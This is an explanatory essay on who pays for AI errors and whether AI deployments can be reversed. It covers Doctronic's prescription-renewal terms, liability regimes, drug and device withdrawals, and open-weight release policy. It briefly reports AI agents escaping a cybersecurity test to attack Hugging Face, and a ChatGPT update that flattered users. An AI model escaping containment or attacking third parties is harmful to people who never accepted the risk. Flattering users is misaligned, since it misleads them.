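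Mello, the Stanford law professor, criticised the disclaimer in March and called for a clear accountability framework. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any problems it causes, but in June Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it was unclear whether the company behind an AI would have the same responsibility. The courts had not settled the question, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

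In May, the state proposed deleting the malpractice waiver. It also wanted Doctronic to stop applying the damages cap to renewals and to stop denying that renewals created a doctor–patient relationship. It reasoned that the AI was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims.

Doctronic has since made most of these changes. By late November 2026, its *Terms of Service* no longer contained the malpractice waiver and recognised a relationship between the patient and the doctor named on the prescription. The company's liability for Utah renewals is now capped at the limits of its own insurance or its affiliated medical group's, instead of at $200.

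The new terms are much better for patients but do not state the insurance limits. A doctor's mistake usually hurts one patient, while a software fault can hurt many before anyone notices. If the insurance paid at most $1 million in total and one fault injured 20 patients, they would get an average of $50,000 each. Utah requires companies in its pilots to insure against harm from AI or set aside their own money for it, but the *Frequently Asked Questions* page of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives no minimum amount.

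Patients must still take most claims to private arbitration individually, unless they opt out within 30 days. Arbitration rulings seldom become public, so other patients may not learn of a fault, and courts will get fewer chances to answer Mello's question. The terms still disclaim liability for Doctronic's free AI tool, which gives general health information, and keep the $200 cap for it.

The doctor named on an AI's prescription renewal is responsible for it "whether or not that physician reviews" it. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Naming a doctor gives an injured patient somebody to sue, but it makes the AI safer only if the doctor can change the AI's instructions or stop it from renewing prescriptions.

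### Four ways to assign the loss

Lawmakers can assign the cost of an AI's errors in several ways. The table compares four of them.

| Approach | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Likely effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional negligence | The doctor or hospital, usually through insurance | Someone gave careless treatment, and it caused the injury | Developers release early, while doctors and hospitals hesitate to use the system |
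| EU product liability | The manufacturer, or an importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU | The product was defective and caused the injury; no need to prove carelessness | Developers test more and may delay release |
| UK self-driving law | The car's insurer, which can then recover the money from whoever was responsible | The car was driving itself and caused the accident | Companies whose cars crash often face higher costs |
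| No-fault fund | A fund financed by a levy or taxes | The product caused the injury, which the fund may presume | Developers release sooner, with less reason to improve the product |

#### Negligence by the professional

A doctor who trusts a usually accurate AI may have acted reasonably even when the AI was wrong, which can leave the patient with nobody to hold responsible. Utah's draft law of November 2026 addresses this. Nonalgorithmic explains that a clinician who acted on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard of care unless they could reasonably have detected the error. If a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, patients could sue whoever controls it, including the developer, as if they were a healthcare provider. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. The state could not waive malpractice liability in its pilot agreements.

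Fear of negligence claims can also discourage hospitals from using a good system. In one of the Brown University experiments mentioned earlier, 652 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, and 73% did when an AI had flagged the bleed. The share fell to 49% when jurors learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. A hospital that buys an AI creates a record of every warning its doctors dismiss, so its lawyers may advise against buying one even if it would help patients.

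Proving causation is even harder. Twenty ill people stay home after using the symptom checker, and 8 of them would otherwise have sought care. If nothing distinguishes the 8 from the other 12, each person has a 40% chance of having been harmed by the checker. Civil courts generally require a chance above 50%, so all 20 would lose their cases and the company would pay nothing for the 8 injuries. If 12 of the 20 had been harmed, all 20 could win, and the company would pay for 8 injuries it had not caused.

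If the company paid each of the 20 people 40% of their loss, its total bill would be correct, but nobody would get the right amount. Some American courts allow something similar when a doctor's negligence reduces a patient's chance of recovery. But a trial of the checker could not establish the 40%, because it cannot show how many people the checker harmed. Evidence about each person would help more. For example, a patient who cancelled a doctor's appointment an hour after using the checker would have a strong case.

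#### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must pay for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data if their product was defective. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Companies cannot escape this liability through their terms of service, so a waiver like Doctronic's original one would not protect them.

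The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. This could help a patient harmed by a model whose workings even its developer doesn't fully understand.

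Under the directive, a developer cannot defeat a claim merely by showing that its system does better on average than the status quo. This suits people who want AI to meet a fixed standard, but it could delay systems that would save lives. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, so people could not use it to recover wages seized after software like MiDAS wrongly accused them of fraud.

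#### Britain's rules for self-driving cars

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is generally not criminally responsible for how a car drives itself. An approved company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must answer to the regulator for the driving. The government plans to have the full system in effect in the second half of 2027.

An earlier law, from 2018, covers compensation. If a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer pays the people injured, including the person in the driver's seat. The insurer can then claim the money back from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. Victims don't have to prove that the software was defective, and the insurer has the money and expertise to argue about that later. If the insurer can't recover the money, car owners pay through their premiums, and the manufacturer has less reason to fix the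 fault.

This arrangement works well for cars because drivers already have to buy insurance, and a crash is easy to recognise. It would be harder to use for medical AI. A patient with a late cancer diagnosis may not know that an AI caused the delay, and an insurer could not pay every patient whose cancer was found late.

#### No-fault funds

Congress responded to the vaccine lawsuits in 1986 by creating a compensation fund. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease it protects against. If someone suffers a listed injury within a set time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. People with other injuries must prove the link. Victims must generally apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court ruled out lawsuits over a vaccine's design. The fund has paid more than $5 billion.

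A fund of this kind would let developers release a beneficial AI they could not otherwise afford to insure. It is also far better for patients than Right to Try, which gives drug makers immunity without setting up a fund. But the vaccine tax is the same for safer and riskier vaccines, so it gives makers no reason to improve their products. An AI fund could instead charge each developer according to the harm its systems had caused. It would still need a way to identify that harm. Some vaccine injuries have a distinctive form and timing, whereas late diagnoses are common even without AI, so it would be harder to tell which ones an AI had caused.

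Funds can also exclude people with serious injuries. Britain's vaccine scheme pays £120,000 to people whom a vaccine has left at least 60% disabled, and nothing to those below that threshold.

### The dispute between doctors and developers

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its August 2026 discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya reported in October that healthcare providers' groups want technology companies to be held responsible for the devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

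This is a good argument about faults in the model itself, because a doctor cannot inspect the training data or retest the model after every update, and a developer can fix a fault for every hospital at once. But providers would also save money if someone else were held responsible, and they control much of what determines whether an AI works, such as the lighting in the Thai eye clinics or how staff at Penda's clinics responded to the AI's advice. If developers paid for every injury, hospitals would have less reason to test systems on their own patients or train their staff.

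Utah's draft law divides responsibility more sensibly. It would protect clinicians from blame for errors they could not reasonably have detected, but a hospital could still be liable for how it chose, set up or monitored the system. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wants clinicians to oversee these devices, but the developers and healthcare systems that contributed to its comments may disagree about who should pay when that oversight fails.

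The FDA cannot settle that question alone, because malpractice claims mostly come under state law, but its decisions can affect whom patients can sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest form of approval. Most AI devices reach the market through easier routes that don't give their makers this protection. If the FDA put generative AI through the strictest route, patients might lose the right to sue developers, leaving only doctors and hospitals. Providers who want developers to be liable for these devices should therefore ask for patients to keep that right.

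### Harm to people who never agreed to the risk

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July incident in which hundreds of the company's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

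Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test and would not have shared in any profit from it. OpenAI chose the test and its safeguards, so it was in the best position to prevent the harm. If OpenAI does not have to pay for such attacks, it has too little financial reason to contain its agents. Delaying the model's release would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents attacked during testing.

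Foreseeability is easiest to dispute the first time something happens. After July, any developer would struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen a similar escape. American courts sometimes avoid this dispute by imposing strict liability for unusually dangerous activities. A company that uses explosives must generally pay for the damage they cause, however careful it was. Courts could also impose strict liability for tests of AI agents that can break into computers. Developers might then run fewer tests and learn less about what their models can do, so a regulator might have to make some tests compulsory.

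Only individuals can claim under the EU's directive, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. Even if California won, the victims might not receive compensation. A state can ask a court to change a company's conduct or impose penalties, but penalties often go to the government. Hugging Face might therefore need to bring its own claim.

No form of liability can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $50 billion runs a test that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $50 million, because it would go bankrupt first. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that courts impose extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Developers would then have a financial reason to prevent disasters they couldn't pay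 for. But this works only if a smaller accident comes first, so a regulator would still need the power to forbid the most dangerous tests.

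## Whether a deployment can be reversed

Releasing a doubtful system early is easier to defend if somebody can withdraw it when it turns out to be bad. In the earlier triage example, using the AI tool during the study was worth 80 QALYs more than waiting for the result, provided that the health service dropped a bad tool the day the study ended. Each year of delay, whether in finishing the study or in withdrawing the tool, loses an expected 20 QALYs, because there is a 40% chance that the tool is bad and loses 50 a year. Four years of delay cancel the advantage of early release.

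### The record of accelerated approval

American drug regulation has the longest record of such withdrawals. Since 1992, the FDA has granted *accelerated approval* to some drugs for serious diseases because they improve a stand-in measure, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The maker must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer, feel better or function better. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

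The FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021. According to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, half had become ordinary approvals, after a median of 3.2 years, and 12% had been withdrawn. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, by the health department's inspector general, shows that most of the others, 104 in total, still had unfinished trials. Of these, 35 had a trial past its planned completion date, including four with trials between five and nearly twelve years late. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials from 2018 to 2021.

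Those figures leave out trials that finished late. *Study: Half of confirmatory studies for accelerated approvals are late* (Eglovitch, 2023) describes research that included them, in which 54% of 177 trials had missed their due date.

Drugs often stayed on sale even after a confirmatory trial failed. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* identifies eight non-cancer drug uses for which a confirmatory trial failed to show a benefit. Three of the eight received ordinary approval because other trials succeeded. The FDA's process led to a withdrawal for trial failure in only one case, more than 11 years after approval.

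Among drugs that were later withdrawn, the median time on the market was 10.4 years for those approved between 1992 and 2001 and 9.7 years for those approved in the next decade. Cancer drugs now seem to be withdrawn much faster. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an analysis in which the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years before 2014 to 3.2 years since. If the analysis groups drugs by approval date, part of that fall may be an illusion, because a drug approved in 2020 cannot yet have taken ten years to be withdrawn. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* gives an average of 5.0 years for 23 withdrawn uses that the FDA had approved on trials without a control group.

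However, doctors don't always wait for the FDA to withdraw a drug's approval before prescribing it less. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) reports that use of some cancer drugs fell after a negative trial, even though the drugs were still on sale for other purposes. Slow withdrawal therefore probably does less harm than one would expect from the dates, at least in cancer.

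Early access has also done a lot of good. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that accelerated approval of cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. The gain was probably very uneven. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* looks at 90 cancer uses, of which 27 had evidence of longer survival, 30 had none, and 33 were unknown.

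### What the 2022 reform changed

Companies have contested only three withdrawals. The first was of Avastin for advanced breast cancer. Its maker appealed even though four confirmatory trials had failed, and the process took 11 months. The process for Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, took 30 months. Makena remained on sale until 2023, four years after a large trial found no benefit.

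In late 2022, Congress gave the FDA a faster withdrawal procedure and allowed it to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. Companies must now report progress on these trials every six months instead of every year. The third contested withdrawal, of the blood-cancer drug Pepaxto, used the new procedure and took seven months.

One case is weak evidence that the procedure works, and the FDA had already become stricter about cancer drugs. It withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since, mostly by asking companies to give them up.

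The rule about starting trials early may matter more, because a trial that begins after approval may struggle to recruit. The FDA now counts a trial as under way only if it has begun enrolling patients and has a realistic completion date. But the agency can make exceptions, and in September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living American patients, before the confirmatory trial had enrolled anyone. The company had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval.

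The reform also leaves the FDA free to keep a drug on the market after its trial fails. In 2024, Ocaliva, a drug for a liver disease, failed to show a benefit, and the agency refused it full approval but let sales continue. Its maker withdrew it in 2025 at the FDA's request, after further safety concerns.

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. In its confirmatory trial, treated children gained 0.65 points more than the placebo group on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA nevertheless granted full approval for children who could walk and extended accelerated approval to those who couldn't. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded that the company stop shipping the therapy. Parents campaigned to get it back, and the FDA allowed shipments to resume for children who could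 still walk. A regulator that releases a product to people with no alternative should expect some of them to fight its withdrawal, even if a trial fails to show that it works.

### Recalls of AI devices

Most AI medical devices in the United States have no confirmatory trial, so they cannot be withdrawn for failing one. Nearly all reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a forward-looking study on patients.

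The FDA's main record of problems after release is its list of recalls, but a recalled device may stay in the hospital. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) quotes the agency's definition, which covers correcting a product as well as removing it, so a software patch can count as a recall.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. In November 2024, 59% of the recalls were still unresolved, and 20 had been open for more than three years. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled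 Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation.

Both teams found more recalls among devices whose companies had reported no clinical testing. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap narrows once the researchers adjust for other differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problem, they estimate that the chance of recall in the first year is 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, but both estimates are very uncertain.

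A recall rate of 5 or 6% reflects only the faults that somebody noticed. A program that works as designed but doesn't help patients would give nobody a reason to recall it. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirmatory data, much as NICE's early-use recommendations last three years. The FDA had to argue for 30 months to end Makena's approval, whereas an expiry rule would have required the company to justify keeping it. But under such a rule, a good product could lose its clearance because its study ran late.

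### When the old service has gone

A hospital that stops using an AI system needs another way to do the work. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. If a screening service reduced its staff to match, returning to double reading would require 79% more reading than the remaining radiologists could do, and new radiologists take years to train.

After deployment, the AI should therefore be compared with the service the hospital could now provide without it, rather than with the old service. Suppose the old service caught 80 of every 100 cancers, the AI service turns out to catch 75, and the reduced staff would catch only 60 without the AI. Adopting the AI was a mistake because the hospital now misses five more cancers in every 100, but switching it off immediately would be worse because the hospital would miss another 15. It should keep the AI until it has hired and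 trained enough people to restore the old service.

A hospital could avoid some of this by still handling a random tenth of its cases the old way. That would keep a few people in practice and provide the comparison group that early-use studies often lack. It would reduce the savings, but being able to reverse the deployment is worth that.

#### Whether staff lose their skill

People may also get worse at work they share with an AI. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5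 percentage points.

The comparison was not randomized, and critics have suggested other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

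In letters published under the title *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), Budzyń and colleagues reply that they meant to generate a hypothesis, which others should now test. They add that if doctors in the control group of a trial of AI have got worse through using AI on other patients, the trial will exaggerate how much the AI helps. Van de Sande and colleagues think doctors may simply shift their attention to other parts of the job. They recommend regular practice with the AI turned off, and separate checks on how well doctors do with and without it.

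A Norwegian trial is closer to an actual withdrawal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. But their margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%, proportionally almost as large as the Polish one.

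*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, so the evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse is currently weak. A longer-term worry is that doctors who train with AI from their first day may never learn to work without it. Neither colonoscopy study tested that, since even Norway's "inexperienced" group had already done at least 100 procedures.

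#### Wider uses and new versions

Products tend to spread beyond their original use, as Elevidys did when the FDA extended it to children who couldn't walk. Software can spread without a regulator's decision. A hospital that bought a program to sort urgent referrals may start using it for routine ones, which nobody has tested it on. Each new use adds people who would object to losing the product. Drug regulators deal with this by withdrawing one use at a time, as when Avastin lost its approval for breast cancer but stayed on sale for other cancers.

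When a study shows that a program does harm, the company can say that an update has fixed the fault. The company may be right, but proving it could take another study. A regulator could require companies to keep the last version it assessed, so that hospitals can return to it while somebody checks the new one.

Updates can also introduce faults, though they don't seem to cause many recalls. Chen and colleagues write that software changes "contribute substantially" to recalls of AI devices, but they attribute only 7 of 162 recalls to such changes and 68 to software design. Companies were still investigating another 37. On these numbers, better testing before release would prevent more recalls than stricter control of updates.

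### Switching software off

AI is easier to withdraw than drugs and implants. A drug company has to recall its product from thousands of pharmacies, and nobody can remove a gene therapy from a patient. A company that runs software on its own servers can switch it off for every customer at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and began reversing it three days later.

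A company can also withdraw software from one place or task, as Waymo did when it stopped freeway trips but kept its cars on ordinary streets. When regulators can only allow a product or ban it, they often lean towards allowing it. A partial withdrawal lets them act on a fault without depriving everyone of the benefit.

But withdrawing a system quickly helps only if people also find the fault quickly. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery, whereas a missed cancer may not be discovered for years. Customers can also force a company to reverse a withdrawal. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days.

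### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can't fully withdraw a general-purpose model after publishing its *weights*, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can then run a copy on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards. If the model proves dangerous, the developer can stop offering the download but can't retrieve copies already made.

Published weights can't be recalled, which is a strong reason to hesitate before publishing them, but keeping them private only helps if it delays people who would do harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this question mathematically, using cybersecurity as the main example. Skilled attackers may be able to steal or copy a similar system, or use a foreign rival's, while small organisations trying to defend themselves often can't. Withholding could therefore delay the defenders more than the attackers.

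Commey scores each release policy as follows:

welfare = total over time of (yearly benefit − yearly harm) − one-time irreversible loss

The benefit includes privacy, competition and the freedom to adapt the system. Harm comes partly from skilled attackers, growing as they gain an advantage over defenders, and partly from opportunists, who attack only if a tool is easy to get. The irreversible loss is the lasting damage from copies that nobody can recall. Later benefits and harms are discounted at a rate of 35% a year.

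The table gives Commey's starting assumptions and the resulting scores. Under the "defenders first" policy, selected defenders get the model early and everyone else gets the weights later, with a penalty of 0.10 for each year of delay.

| Policy | Yearly benefit | Yearly opportunistic misuse | Irreversible loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access only | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | −1.46 |
| Defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | 0.17, then 0.34 | 0.02, then 0.24 | 0.38, but later | −1.07 |
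| Open weights with safeguards | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.38 | −1.11 |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.52 | −1.96 |

Safeguards help even though skilled attackers can remove them, because they still put off many opportunists.

#### Who gains from release

In Commey's starting case, a skilled attacker takes 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and a defender takes 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of skilled attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack one. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it adds more to the defenders' abilities than to the skilled attackers'. But hardly any opportunists would have found a substitute by then, so they would gain the most.

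Commey cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that, on cybersecurity tests, the best open-weight models now match closed models released four to seven months earlier. This suggests attackers don't have to wait long for an open-weight model that matches a closed one, although they still need time and equipment to use it.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models run by other firms. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

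#### What a head start for defenders adds

Giving defenders the model first creates a head start only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's model, the chance of this is:

*d* ÷ (*d* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*d* + *a*)*t*))

Here *t* is the length of the head start in years, *d* is one divided by the average time defenders need, and *a* is one divided by the average time attackers need. The table's first row uses Commey's starting assumptions, and the last uses Commey's example of a nearly useless head start. The middle row is an added illustration.

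| Defenders need on average | Attackers need on average | Six-month head start | One-year head start | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 26% | 32% | 33% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 10% | 11% | 11% |

Helping defenders work faster is far more effective than giving them a longer head start. A developer could speed them up by paying for staff to write and install fixes.

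In the model, delaying publication works better when opportunistic misuse is severe and skilled attackers are slow to find substitutes. Publishing compares more favorably as those attackers find substitutes faster, provided that many independent defenders use the system. If an attacker already has an equivalent system, withholding this one doesn't remove that attacker's ability, though it may still stop opportunists.

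#### Which results rest on guesses

The formulas follow from Commey's assumptions about how substitutes spread, but the ranking of the four policies depends on numbers that Commey chose for illustration. It depends especially on the assumed benefit of openness, with publishing with safeguards bringing 0.26 a year more benefit than controlled access. If that advantage were halved, controlled access would score slightly better than immediate publication.

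Commey tested the model with 2,048 combinations of inputs, and controlled access was the best option in 18% of them. The share was 8% with a narrower range of inputs and 32% with a wider one. Commey warns against reading these shares as probabilities. Nobody has measured several of the main inputs, including how long attackers need to find a substitute and how much harm opportunists would do. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what a developer should find out than for arguing for or against publishing.

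### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic has tried to help defenders without giving up control. In November 2026, it released one underlying model under two names, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

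In Commey's terms, this is controlled access with an extra tier for selected users. It resembles the defenders-first policy but does not end with publishing the weights, so Anthropic can still cut off a customer or tighten the safeguards. How much the arrangement helps defenders depends on how many of them apply and are accepted. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software might need Mythos as much as a bank does but find it harder to qualify.

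Anthropic restricts access because of possible misuse as well as error, and the two risks call for different reasoning. Hospitals limit a skin-cancer program because it may give the wrong answer, so a more accurate version deserves wider use. Greater accuracy makes a model that can break into computers more useful to defenders, but also more dangerous to the public when attackers use it, so a lower error rate isn't enough to decide who should have it.

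Consent also matters less than it does in expanded access to drugs, because a customer can't accept the risk of a cyberattack on behalf of its victims. Need isn't enough either, since the developer has to judge whether it can trust the applicant.

Misuse is harder to reverse than a model's mistakes. If a hosted model gives bad medical advice, switching it off protects future patients. But an attacker who has used the model to find a weakness in a hospital's network keeps that knowledge after losing access, so the developer has to rely more on checking who applies for access and watching how they use the model. The developer must also guard the weights, because a thief who copied them could keep using the model after the developer had withdrawn it from everyone else.
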